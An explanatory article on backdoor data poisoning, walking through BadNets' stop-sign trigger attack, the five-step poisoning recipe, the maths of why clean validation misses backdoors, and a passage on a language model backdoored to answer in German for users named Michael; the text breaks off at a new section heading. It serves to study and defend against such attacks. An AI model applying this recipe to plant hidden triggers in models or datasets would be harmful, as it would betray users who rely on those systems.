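# Backdoor data poisoning as a stress test: BadNets and the road-sign sticker attack

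## What is a backdoored model?

A backdoored model is a machine-learning model with a hidden rule. When a particular mark appears in the input, the model gives an answer that an attacker chose in advance. On ordinary inputs, it works as its users expect. The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which describes a traffic-sign recogniser that handled normal signs about as well as a model without the backdoor, but labelled a stop sign as a speed-limit sign if it had a yellow square on it, roughly the size of a Post-it note. The paper calls such a network a BadNet. The researchers were worried because training a large network took weeks of expensive computing, so many people paid someone else to do it or downloaded a finished network, and had no easy way to check what else it had learned.

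Attackers usually plant the rule by data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. The rule goes unnoticed because of how developers train and test image models.

### How image models learn, and how developers test them

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. It receives a greyscale picture as numbers, one per pixel, so a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels is 784 numbers. From these it computes a probability for each class (here, the digits 0 to 9) and returns the class with the highest probability as the label.

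A neural network converts its input into an output in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds constants called biases, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. Layer $i$ computes $a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$, where $a_{i-1}$ is the output of the previous layer. Engineers choose the number and size of the layers, and training sets the weights, which can number in the millions.

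For training, developers need labelled examples: pairs of an image $x_i$ and a label $z_i$ naming what it shows. A loss function measures how far the network's output lies from the label, and the training algorithm adjusts all the weights and biases together, written $\Theta$, to make the total loss small:

$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\right)$$

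Here $F_\Theta$ is the network and $S$ is the number of examples. The sum uses the labels as given, so if someone has labelled a stop sign "speed limit", the algorithm adjusts the weights toward that answer just as it would toward a correct one.

A low total error on the training examples proves little, since a network with millions of weights can fit its examples closely and still fail on new pictures. Developers therefore keep some labelled images, called the validation set, out of training and measure the share that the model classifies correctly. This gives a reasonable estimate of how the model will do on similar images. It does not measure how the model will do on kinds of image missing from the set, and a validation set of road signs will not normally include signs with yellow squares stuck on them.

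A car's camera captures a whole street, not one cropped sign, so the car needs an object detector rather than just a classifier. A detector finds the objects in a scene and labels each one. Gu and colleagues used a detector called Faster R-CNN, in which one network extracts visual features from the frame, a second proposes boxes that might contain something of interest, and a third labels the contents of each box as a type of sign or as no sign. Detectors can be attacked in more ways than classifiers. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, list backdoors that make a detector miss an object or put the box in the wrong place, and they warn that defences built for classifiers do not automatically work for detectors.

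### Two measures and two aims

The mark that activates a backdoor is called the trigger. It can be digital, pasted into the image file by the attacker, or physical, a real object in front of the camera. The wrong answer that the attacker wants is called the target class. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, adds that the trigger has to be rare in normal operation, since otherwise the model would misbehave in everyday use and people would grow suspicious. A yellow square on a stop sign is rare enough to be a trigger, but the colour red is too common.

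Researchers describe a backdoored model with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs, without the trigger, that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wants. Writing $T(x)$ for the image $x$ with the trigger added, $y$ for the true label and $y_{tgt}$ for the target class, Abbasi and colleagues define them as

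$$\text{CA} = \Pr\left[f(x) = y\right], \qquad \text{ASR} = \Pr\left[f(T(x)) = y_{tgt}\right]$$

with both probabilities running over a set of test images. A careful evaluator leaves images that already belong to the target class out of the second calculation. Otherwise an honest digit classifier would score about 10% against any target digit, merely by being right about that digit. For a detector, the attack success rate becomes the share of triggered scenes in which the intended failure happens.

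A successfully backdoored model is accurate on clean inputs and reliably gives the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present. Gu and colleagues showed this first on handwritten digits, with a small bright mark in the bottom right corner as the trigger. In one version, the mark made the model read each digit as the next one, so it classified a marked 3 as a 4.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
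|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 99.50% | not applicable |
| BadNet | 99.52% | 99.44% |

The BadNet's lead on ordinary digits is a meaningless couple of images in ten thousand, so a buyer who compared the two networks on clean digits would have no reason to prefer the one without the backdoor. Checking each digit separately would not have helped much either, because the error on clean images rose by at most 0.2 percentage points for any single digit. The road-sign BadNet did less well, scoring roughly 90% on each measure.

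The attacker's aims follow the same division. Gu and colleagues imagined a user who sends a network design and a training set to an outside trainer and gets the weights back. The user does not fully trust the trainer, so she checks the network on a validation set that she has kept to herself and accepts it only if the accuracy reaches some threshold $a^*$. She might take the threshold from a contract, or from a simpler model that she trained in-house. The attacker, who is the trainer, returns malicious weights $\Theta^{adv}$ in place of the honest $\Theta^*$. These have to pass the check:

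$$\mathcal{A}\left(F_{\Theta^{adv}}, D_{valid}\right) \ge a^*$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ stands for accuracy and $D_{valid}$ for the user's validation set. They also have to give the attacker's answer whenever the trigger is present. Let $\mathcal{P}(x)$ equal 1 if image $x$ contains the trigger and 0 if not, and let $l(x)$ be the label the attacker wants. Then, for every $x$ with $\mathcal{P}(x) = 1$,

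$$\arg\max F_{\Theta^{adv}}(x) = l(x) \ne \arg\max F_{\Theta^*}(x)$$

The two conditions hardly constrain each other. The user's check tests the network only on the images in her validation set. If none of those contains the trigger, the attacker can choose how the network responds to images that do. He doesn't need to see her validation set, as long as the network does its ordinary task well.

Under the definition of $\mathcal{P}$, the trigger can be any property that a network can learn to recognise, not just a sticker or other patch of the image. The definition also covers untargeted attacks, in which the attacker wants any wrong answer rather than a particular one. The condition "for every $x$" is an ideal, and the attack success rate measures how close a real attack comes to it.

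Backdoors get into models by three main routes. An attacker can add poisoned examples to a dataset that the victim unknowingly trains on. If the victim outsources training to an attacker, the attacker controls the whole process and returns the finished weights. The victim can also download a backdoored model from a public collection and adapt it to a new task, a common shortcut known as transfer learning. These routes can overlap. In Gu and colleagues' work, the dishonest trainer had full control of the process but still relied mainly on poisoned data. *SoK* (2025), a study of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, also lists malicious training code and direct edits to a model's weights.

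When the attacker uses poisoned data, the poisoning rate is the share of training examples that he has planted or altered. In the original attack, the planted examples have false labels, such as a stop sign labeled "speed limit", and a person looking through the data could spot them. In a clean-label attack, every planted example has a label that looks correct to a human. According to NIST, clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned examples but assume a more realistic attacker, who can supply images but can't control how other people label them.

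### The other stop-sign stickers

In the same year, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) also used stickers on a stop sign to make a neural network classify it as a speed limit sign. The two attacks are easy to confuse, but they work in opposite ways. Eykholt's group trained a sign classifier without any tampering, on the 17 most common signs in an American dataset, and it reached 91% accuracy. Then they looked for a pattern of stickers that would fool it.

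An input altered to fool an honestly trained model is called an adversarial example, and finding one is an optimisation problem. In its simplest form the attacker searches for a change $\delta$ to the image $x$ that makes

$$\lambda \lVert \delta \rVert_p + J\left(f_\theta(x+\delta), y^*\right)$$

as small as possible. The first term keeps the change small. The second is the network's loss when measured against the wrong label $y^*$, so driving it down drives the network toward that label. To get from an image file to a real sign, Eykholt and colleagues averaged the second term over many photographs taken at different distances and angles. They added a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and they confined the change to regions of the sign's surface that they had shaped to look like graffiti. The calculation used the network's internal weights.

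The resulting black and white stickers made the network classify the stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 combinations of distance and angle in the lab, and in 84.8% of the video frames from a car driving toward it. Another set, which spelled out words like ordinary graffiti, succeeded in 66.67% of the lab tests, so the shape of the stickers mattered. The researchers computed new stickers for a second network, trained mostly on German signs. All of these figures are for signs that the researchers had cropped from the images by hand. With looser, partly random cropping, the success rate against the first network fell to about 70%.

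A backdoor attacker picks a sticker and then trains the network to respond to it, whereas Eykholt and colleagues had to compute stickers that would fool an existing network. The trigger can be almost anything because the attacker has taught it to the model. Gu and colleagues used a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, and all three worked. They drew the contrast with computed stickers themselves, citing an early version of that work under Evtimov's name, and pointed out that an attacker who is free to choose the trigger could make it less noticeable.

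This freedom requires access to some stage of training, which an adversarial attacker does not need. *Backdoor Learning* (2020), a survey, counters that an adversarial attacker has to compute changes to the input, which often takes many queries to the model and can be too slow to do in real time. This drawback matters less for road signs, because Eykholt and colleagues computed their stickers once, in advance, and the printed stickers kept working from many viewpoints. Both attacks also require someone to physically attach something to the sign.

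A better way to distinguish backdoor attacks from adversarial examples is by how widely each works. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a single trigger can work on any input and on any model trained on the poisoned data, whereas an adversarial example is usually made for one input. The distinction is not absolute, because researchers have computed "universal" perturbations that fool a network on most images and sometimes work on other networks too, although these tend to be less effective.

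The distinction matters for defence. Gu and colleagues described adversarial inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models" and expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone fixed those bugs, because recognising some property of an input and treating such inputs specially is what neural networks are for. *Backdoor Learning* cites an experiment which found that adversarial training, a standard defence in which developers train a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels, may even make the model more vulnerable to backdoors.

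### Poisoning before 2017

Researchers had been poisoning training data for a decade before BadNets, mostly to attack security software that learned from data outsiders sent it. NIST dates the first known case to 2006. In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues attacked Polygraph, a program that collected suspicious network traffic and worked out which strings of bytes identified a worm (a malicious program that copies itself between machines). Their worm sent out a decoy with every real copy of itself. The decoys shared random strings with the real copies but lacked the bytes the worm needed to break in, so Polygraph built its signatures from the wrong strings. Polygraph's designers had reported that it could cope with 80% noise in its data, but 50% deliberate noise was enough to stop it from reliably producing useful signatures.

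Poisoning can work even when the training labels are correct. *Paragraph*, published the same year by Newsome, Karp and Song, described a "red herring" attack on Polygraph, in which the worm's author adds unnecessary strings to genuine worm samples. The learner comes to rely on those strings, so later copies of the worm evade detection by leaving them out. Attacks like this let a worm infect 33% of vulnerable machines, when Polygraph could otherwise have stopped it at 0.5%. The planted strings resemble a backdoor trigger, except that the worm's author benefits from removing them, whereas a backdoor attacker benefits from adding the trigger.

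The next attacks were on spam filters. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues filled emails with tens of thousands of ordinary words, and the victim correctly marked them as spam. SpamBayes, a popular filter, then treated ordinary words as signs of spam. About a hundred such emails in a training set of 10,000 made the filter useless. A narrower attack used words the attacker expected to appear in a particular message, such as a competitor's bid, and could keep that message out of the inbox 90% of the time.

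NIST observes that attacks which degrade a whole model usually show up in its standard performance figures. A user soon notices, for example, when a filter starts throwing away all her mail. The earlier work that Gu and colleagues considered closest to their own had the same weakness. In that work, Shen and colleagues attacked a network that many users train together. An attacker who poisoned 10% of the data could get one class misclassified 99% of the time, but a validation set would have exposed the failure. BadNets tied the failure to a trigger that the validation set did not contain. NIST counts it as the first backdoor poisoning attack, and notes that Chen and colleagues introduced a version with the trigger blended into the training images at about the same time.

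## How does poisoned data create a backdoor?

An attacker can create a backdoor without changing the training program. The attacker adds examples in which the trigger always appears with the wrong label, and ordinary training fits the network to them along with the rest of the data.

### The recipe

Gu and colleagues planted their backdoors in five steps:

1. Pick some of the training images at random and copy them.
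2. Add the trigger to each copy.
3. Change each copy's label to the one the attacker wants.
4. Mix the copies into the original training set.
5. Train the network as usual.

Later researchers have reused this procedure with small changes. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a simple version in which the trigger is a 3-by-3-pixel white square in the bottom right corner and every poisoned image is labeled "class 0". This version alters the chosen images instead of adding altered copies. When copies are used, each original stays in the training set under its correct label, so the set contains pairs of images that differ only in the trigger and the label.

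Training on the mixture minimises a single sum, which Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, split into two parts. With $n$ clean images $x_i$, their labels $z_i$, and $m$ planted images made by adding the trigger $T$ to images $x_j$, it reads

$$\min_{\Theta} \; \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\right)}_{\text{clean loss}} \; + \; \underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta(T(x_j)), y_{tgt}\right)}_{\text{attack loss}}$$

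The clean loss is small when the network labels ordinary images correctly. The attack loss is small when the network assigns the target class to images with the trigger. Standard training reduces both together, which achieves both of the attacker's aims. Each planted image counts as much as a clean one, so the poisoning rate, $m/(n+m)$, determines the attack loss's weight in the total.

The two parts could conflict, since the network might give up some accuracy on clean images to fit the planted ones. Wenger's group tested for this in face-recognition networks, using a pair of glasses as the trigger. The loss on clean faces fell along much the same curve with or without the backdoor, and any learning rate (the size of the training steps) that worked for clean faces also worked for planting the backdoor. A very small model shows why the conflict can be so mild.

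### A worked example

Suppose that a model has to tell stop signs from speed-limit signs using two inputs. The input $o$ is 1 if the sign is an octagon and 0 if not, and $s$ is 1 if there is a sticker on it and 0 if not. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, computes the probability that the sign is a speed limit as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_o o + w_s s)}}$$

and training sets the three numbers $b$, $w_o$ and $w_s$. The training data consist of 2,000 clean signs, half of each kind and none with a sticker, plus 50 stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit". The poisoning rate is therefore about 2.4%.

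The training algorithm changes each weight according to the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. If $z_i$ is 1 for the label "speed limit" and 0 for "stop", the gradient on the sticker weight is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_s} = \sum_i (p_i - z_i)\, s_i$$

Every clean sign has $s_i = 0$, so it adds nothing to this sum, however well or badly the model classifies it. The 50 planted signs have label 1, and $p_i$ is always below 1, so each of their terms is negative and every training step increases $w_s$.

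To put numbers on this, suppose that training on the clean signs has reached $b = 4$ and $w_o = -8$. With $w_s = 0$, the gradient from the planted signs is $50 \times (0.018 - 1)$, or about $-49$. As the sticker weight rises past 4, the model begins to label stickered stop signs as speed limits. At 8 it does so with great confidence:

| Sign | $o$ | $s$ | Probability of "speed limit" when $w_s = 0$ | When $w_s = 8$ |
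|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain speed limit | 0 | 0 | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Plain stop sign | 1 | 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Stickered stop sign | 1 | 1 | 1.8% | 98.2% |

The predictions for clean signs do not move at all, because the model multiplies $w_s$ by zero when there is no sticker.

The planted signs are octagons too, so at first they pull on $w_o$ and $b$ as hard as on $w_s$. But the 1,000 plain stop signs pull $w_o$ and $b$ the other way. Without the sticker input, the best-fitting model would give every octagon a probability of $50/1{,}050$, or about 5%, of being a speed limit, and would still label them all as stop signs. With the sticker input, even this small effect fades, because the rising $w_s$ brings the model's answers for the planted signs closer to their labels, which weakens their pull.

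The result changes if the data also contain stickered stop signs with the correct label. Each of these pushes $w_s$ down. If there are $k$ of them, the two forces balance when $50(1-p) = kp$, which gives

$$p = \frac{50}{50 + k}$$

With 10 honest stickered stop signs, the model still gives a stickered stop sign an 83% chance of being a speed limit, so the backdoor works. With 50, the chance is 50%, and with 200 it drops to 20% and the attack fails. The 2,000 plain signs don't enter into the formula. Honest speed-limit signs with stickers don't weaken the backdoor either, because they push $w_s$ up along with the planted ones. A rare trigger keeps the backdoor hidden in everyday use, and it also means that few honest examples counteract the planted ones.

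### The handwritten-digit experiments

An image has no separate input for "sticker", so a real network has to learn to detect the trigger from pixels. Gu and colleagues wanted to know whether a standard network could do this and still read digits. An attacker who could choose the design could build three networks: one to read digits correctly, one to give the wrong answers, and one to detect the trigger and choose between the other two. In their scenario, however, the user has fixed the design, so one ordinary network has to do all three jobs.

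BadNets used MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and a common neural network design with four layers of weights. The first two are convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights called filters across the image.

The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of them in the bottom right corner of the image. The researchers checked that this corner was dark in all the clean images, so that no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor by accident. The dark corner also makes the experiment similar to the worked example, where the sticker input was zero in all the clean data. However, a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image, so clean digits still affect the weights that detect the trigger.

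In the simpler kind of attack, the network was trained to label triggered images of one digit as another specific digit. The researchers tested all 90 combinations of original and target digit with the single-pixel trigger. The attack failed most often when turning 1s into 5s, where 0.09% of the triggered images did not get the attacker's label. On clean images, the backdoored networks' error rates ranged from 0.05 percentage points below to 0.17 points above that of a network trained without poisoned data.

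The attack that Gu and colleagues call all-to-all, which turns each digit into the next one up, is more demanding because the network has to recognise the digit as well as the trigger. Even so, the network made hardly more errors with the trigger than without it. The digit 9 had the highest error rate, 0.99% both with the trigger and without it. The similar error rates suggest that most of the failures were misreadings of untidy digits, and that the network almost never missed the trigger.

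Gu and colleagues then examined the filters in the first layer and found, for both triggers, some that seemed only to detect the trigger. The road-sign networks had no such filters, though some neurons in a later layer responded to the stickers. They also varied the share of planted images in the training set. A larger share lowered the error on triggered images and raised it on clean ones, and the attack already succeeded at 10%.

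In some cases, the training error did not converge until the researchers changed the step size or the number of images per step. A dishonest trainer can make these changes, but someone who only adds poisoned images to a public dataset can't.

### What the clean images contribute

In the worked example, the clean signs don't interfere with the sticker weight. They also lead the model to associate the wrong label with the sticker rather than the octagon. Without the 1,000 plain stop signs, every octagon in the data would be labeled "speed limit", and the model would misread stop signs with or without a sticker, which any validation set would expose.

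In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) took a small network that already read digits with about 97% accuracy and trained it further on a poisoned set. The set contained 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white square in the corner and the label "7", and 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. Afterwards the network read 83.5% of 0s to 4s without the square as 7s. When the researchers added correctly labelled 0s to 4s without the square to the training set, the network read 0s to 4s as 7s only if they had the square.

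Adding clean 0s to 4s also made the backdoor spread to digits that had never been poisoned. None of the 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s in the training set had the trigger, and at first the model classified only 9.8% of test images of those digits as 7s when they carried the square. Adding 9,000 clean 0s to 4s to the training set raised that figure to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it from 9.8% to 6.2%, so the spread depended on adding clean images of the poisoned digits, not on the quantity of clean data.

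To explain this, Clarke and colleagues use a regression with two features, one for the task and one for the trigger, and a penalty that keeps the weights small. Poisoned examples always contain both features, so they give no way to tell which of the two goes with the attacker's label. The penalty then favours the task feature, because it is the larger one and needs a smaller weight to produce the same effect. Clean examples contain the task feature without the attacker's label and so rule that solution out. The strength of the trigger on its own, from 0 to 1, comes out as

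$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean ones resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ stand for the penalty's resistance to putting weight on the task and on the trigger, with $a$ much smaller than $c$. Using the illustrative values in the paper, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, a set of 5,000 poisoned examples gives $L \approx 0.03$ by itself and $L \approx 0.76$ after the addition of 100,000 closely matching clean ones.

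They observed a similar jump in a language model. The intended backdoor was to answer in German whenever the user's name was Michael. Training on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone never produced this behavior, even with as many training steps as they used for the largest mixture. When they added 100,000 clean examples, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time. However, the formula leaves out the training algorithm, which had a large effect in their tests, and it can't explain why enough poisoned data sometimes works without any clean data.

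### Why a clean validation set misses the rule

In the worked example, accuracy on signs without stickers would be the same whether the sticker weight $w_s$ were 8, 0 or $-100$, so even a very large validation set of plain signs would contain no information about that weight.

A real network does not fully separate the trigger detector from everything else, because they share layers, so the clean error can change slightly. But in the digit attacks it barely rose, and a user would need a copy of the same network trained on clean data to notice the difference. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) derived how small the change should be in a simplified model with two equally common classes. If the attacker poisons a fraction $\pi$ of one class, clean accuracy changes only in proportion to $\pi^2$. The poison moves one class closer to the decision boundary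 and the other further from it, so to a first approximation the losses and gains cancel.

Accuracy on the training data doesn't reveal the backdoor either. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, a 2025 thesis, points out that a backdoored model has low error on both the corrupted training set and clean new data. Its training error is low because the model also fits the false labels, which count as correct answers in that set.

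For the same reason, validating on a random part of a poisoned dataset can make matters worse. If a developer held back a tenth of the signs in the worked example, about five of them would be stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit". The backdoored model would score slightly higher than a sound one because it would predict those false labels.

### Why networks learn triggers so easily

In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Yaron Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) proved that, for linear models with a squared loss, the most damaging trigger of a given size changes the image in the direction in which clean images vary least. The clean data counteract the trigger least in that direction. The sticker in the worked example was an extreme case, because the clean signs did not vary at all in the feature it changed. The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained ResNet-18, a standard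 deep network, on two classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

Their title refers to a stranger finding. If the trigger used after training has a fixed strength, making the training trigger stronger helps the attack only up to a point, and then weakens it. The worked example shows the same effect. Suppose the stickers on the planted signs were so vivid that $s$ equalled 4 instead of 1. A sticker weight of 2 would then be enough to fit the planted signs, and they would barely push $w_s$ any higher. An ordinary sticker with $s = 1$ would now raise the probability of "speed limit" on a stop sign to only about 12%.

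Linear models understate the problem, according to Seddik and Seddik, because they can't build new features. The two researchers compared a linear classifier with one that had a single extra unit, which responds to the square of some feature of the input. Clean data left this unit switched off. Poisoned data switched it on and, when the researchers trained the feature as well, turned it largely toward the trigger. The trigger strength $\alpha$ that an attacker needs then grows much more slowly as the poison gets scarcer:

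$$\alpha_{\text{linear}} \propto \pi^{-1/2}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{feature learning}} \propto \pi^{-1/4}$$

With a hundredth of the poison, the trigger must be ten times as strong for the linear model, but only about three times as strong for the model with the extra unit. In a test based on handwritten 3s and 8s, with 1% of one class poisoned, the attack success rate was 97% with the extra unit and 15% without it. In Seddik and Seddik's formula, the required trigger strength rises with the spread of the clean data along the trigger. This contradicts their remark that a weaker trigger is enough in directions where the data vary a lot, which would also contradict Flynn's group.

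Most of the experimental work explains backdoors as shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a simple cue that happens to predict the label and neglects the harder features that people would use. This can happen without an attacker. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) reports "natural backdoors" in models that analyse computer code. The models relied too heavily on certain words that appeared with a particular label in biased but untampered training data, and those words then worked as triggers. A planted trigger is an unusually good shortcut because the attacker makes it simple and always pairs it with the same label.

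In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a shortcut to a deep network. The shortcut was a branch of only two layers running straight from the image to the final classifier, and they averaged its output with the deep network's. Under all five attacks they tried, the short branch had a higher attack success rate and a lower clean accuracy than the deep network early in training. Their explanation is that the trigger looks much the same in every poisoned image, so a few neurons are enough to detect it, whereas recognising an ordinary object takes many features in combination.

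Simple rules also tend to be quick to learn. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned a tenth of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the loss on clean and poisoned images separately. The loss on poisoned images fell faster for all nine. For six of the attacks, including BadNets, it was close to zero after two passes through the data. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, attributes this to the gradients. Clean images push the network toward many different classes, while poisoned images all push it toward one, so their effects add up. Each push is also large because the poisoned images start out looking like many different things and must all end up with the same label.

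The network still processes the rest of the image after it detects the trigger. In *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated how much information about the input remains in a network's last hidden layer. The estimate was higher for images with a BadNets trigger than for clean classes, and they conclude that the network encodes both the trigger and the original object. This fits the all-to-all attack on digits, which couldn't work unless the network encoded both. However, the higher estimate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the poisoned images came from all ten classes, and a mixture of classes would probably score higher than a single class even without a trigger.

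Li and colleagues argued that fast learning is a basic requirement for a successful backdoor, but later results make this doubtful. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) agree in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* that poisoned images are generally easier to learn, but they found that some clean images reach an equally low loss. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) reports a clearer exception, which occurs when developers retrain only the last few layers of a finished network. In that setting, the attack loss for BadNets falls at about the same pace as the clean loss, while the attack loss for a trigger blended faintly into the whole image falls more slowly than the clean loss. Both backdoors still worked, with success rates of 92% and 89% on CIFAR-10.

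A model's starting weights also affect how readily it learns a backdoor. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) compares two models trained on the same data, including 100 poisoned images. One started from random weights and the other from weights already trained on clean photographs. The pretrained model was much less likely to learn the backdoor, especially early in training. The paper's explanation is that trigger and natural features compete at the start of training, and that the trigger is harder to learn once the model has learned the natural features.

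A backdoor can appear late in training. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) studies image models, called students, that learn from another model instead of from labelled data. The attack success rate stayed near zero for a long time, then rose sharply within a short stretch of training, at a point that varied from run to run. The rise may look sudden partly because of how success is measured. In the worked example, the sticker weight rises from the first step, but the attack success rate stays at zero until the weight passes 4, then jumps to 100%.

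## What did the BadNets road-sign experiments find?

Gu and colleagues got a detector to classify more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on ordinary signs stayed within three percentage points of that of a detector trained on clean data. The attack worked even though the sticker's position and size varied with the sign's place in the street scene, whereas the trigger in the digit experiments always sat in the same dark corner of a small image. However, they added almost all of the stickers to image files by computer, and their only evidence that a real sticker works is one photograph.

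### The detector and the signs

The researchers used the Faster R-CNN detector without changing its design. Its five convolutional layers extract visual features, and its three fully connected layers label the proposed boxes.

The dataset had 8,612 images of American roads, with a box and a label for each sign. UC San Diego's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset* describes the original collection, in which signs range from 6 by 6 to 167 by 168 pixels and frames come from several cameras. Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi (2014), in *Traffic sign detection for U.S. roads*, had enlarged the collection and tested an older detector on three broad classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs of any speed, and yellow diamond warning signs. Gu and colleagues trained on the same three classes. Their detector therefore did not distinguish between speed limits, so a successful attack made it report a speed-limit sign but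 no particular speed.

Each of the three triggers, the yellow square, the bomb and the flower, was about the size of a Post-it note and sat near the bottom of the sign. To poison an image, the researchers scaled the trigger in proportion to the box around the sign and pasted it on. The dataset didn't record the angle of each sign, so they could not tilt the trigger to match. On a sign seen from the side, the pasted trigger therefore looked wider than a real sticker would.

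Colour may have made the pasted triggers easier to learn than real stickers. Only 3,156 of the 7,855 labelled signs in the original collection, about 40%, appear in colour images. Gu and colleagues do not say how they handled the greyscale images. If they pasted a bright yellow square into one, it would have been the only colour in the image.

The experiments covered six BadNets, two for each trigger. The single-target attack aimed to make the network classify a stickered stop sign as a speed-limit sign. The random-target attack aimed to make it misclassify any stickered sign as any other sign. *BadNets* does not report the poisoning rate for either attack. When Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) repeated the random-target attack in *Fine-Pruning*, they added a poisoned copy of every training image, for a poisoning rate of 50%. If the original rate was similar, the road-sign results are little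 evidence of what an attacker could do with a handful of images.

### Stop signs read as speed limits

The single-target attack worked with all three triggers. The first four rows give accuracy on signs without stickers, and the last gives the attack success rate.

| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | 89.7% | 87.8% | 88.4% | 89.9% |
| Speed-limit signs | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
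| Warning signs | 91.0% | 93.3% | 91.4% | 93.1% |
| Average | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Stickered stop signs read as speed limits | not reported | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

The blank in the last row leaves open how often an honest network would also misread stickered stop signs. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg give a figure in the instructions for their code, from a new run with a slightly different implementation and a different split of the images into training and test sets. In that run, the honest network read fewer than 1.5% of stickered stop signs as speed limits. The backdoor therefore accounts for nearly all of the 90%.

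In all three BadNets, the attack succeeded on stickered stop signs slightly more often than the network recognised plain ones. The detector may have missed many of the signs on which the attack failed, since it has to find a sign before it can mislabel it. Most failures in the all-to-all attack on digits seemed to have a similar cause.

All three BadNets were less accurate than the honest network on ordinary speed-limit signs, which the averages don't show. With the bomb as the trigger, accuracy on these signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, doubling the error rate. It fell by 5.4 points with the yellow square and 3.6 with the flower. All three BadNets were slightly more accurate than the honest network on warning signs.

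The averages in the table seem to give warning signs more weight than the other two classes. If all three counted equally, the bomb network would average 85.4%, not 87.1%. Weights of about 30% for stop signs, 23% for speed limits and 47% for warnings reproduce every average to within a tenth of a point, which suggests that nearly half the test signs were warnings. Gu and colleagues wrote that a network could learn a trigger like the yellow square with less than a 1% drop in clean accuracy. The drop is 0.7 points with their weighting, but would be 1.7 with equal weights.

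It is tempting to conclude that the bomb trigger interfered with the recognition of speed-limit signs, which are hard to detect in the first place. The older detector that Møgelmose and colleagues tested found 93.6% of American stop signs but only 47.7% of speed-limit signs, which have no distinctive shape or colour. But the damage did not recur in the new run:

| New run | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
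|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | 89.1% | 86.8% | 88.6% | 89.0% |
| Speed-limit signs | 83.3% | 82.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Warning signs | 91.8% | 90.5% | 91.3% | 91.4% |
| Stickered stop signs read as speed limits | under 1.5% | 90.9% | 91.9% | 92.1% |

This time the bomb network did slightly better on speed-limit signs than the honestly trained network. The honestly trained network scored five points lower on those signs than in the paper, even with no attacker involved. Most of the 12-point loss in the first experiment was therefore probably due to chance in one training run or one data split.

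The flower also replaced the bomb as the most effective trigger in the new run, although the three triggers were only 1.2 points apart. Quartz's *Researchers built an invisible back door to hack AI's decisions* had singled out the bomb as the best at fooling the network, based on the 94.2% figure.

Differences of this size mean little on a test set like this one. Liu and colleagues divided the images into 6,889 for training and 1,724 for testing. If each image shows about one sign, the test set holds roughly 500 stop signs, and chance alone could move a success rate of 90% by two or three percentage points either way. The uncertainty is larger than that because the images are video frames, and many show the same sign. In one set of driving videos from the collection, Møgelmose and colleagues counted 682 detections of 77 stop signs. Gu and colleagues do not say whether they kept all the frames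 of a given sign together in either the training set or the test set. If they did not, the training images included some of the test signs, seen from a few metres nearer or farther away.

A user who checked only average accuracy would probably have accepted any of these networks. All three BadNets in the original experiment pass with a threshold $a^*$ of 85%. Requiring 80% accuracy on each class would have rejected the first bomb network, but only because that network had a fault the attack did not need.

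### When any wrong answer will do

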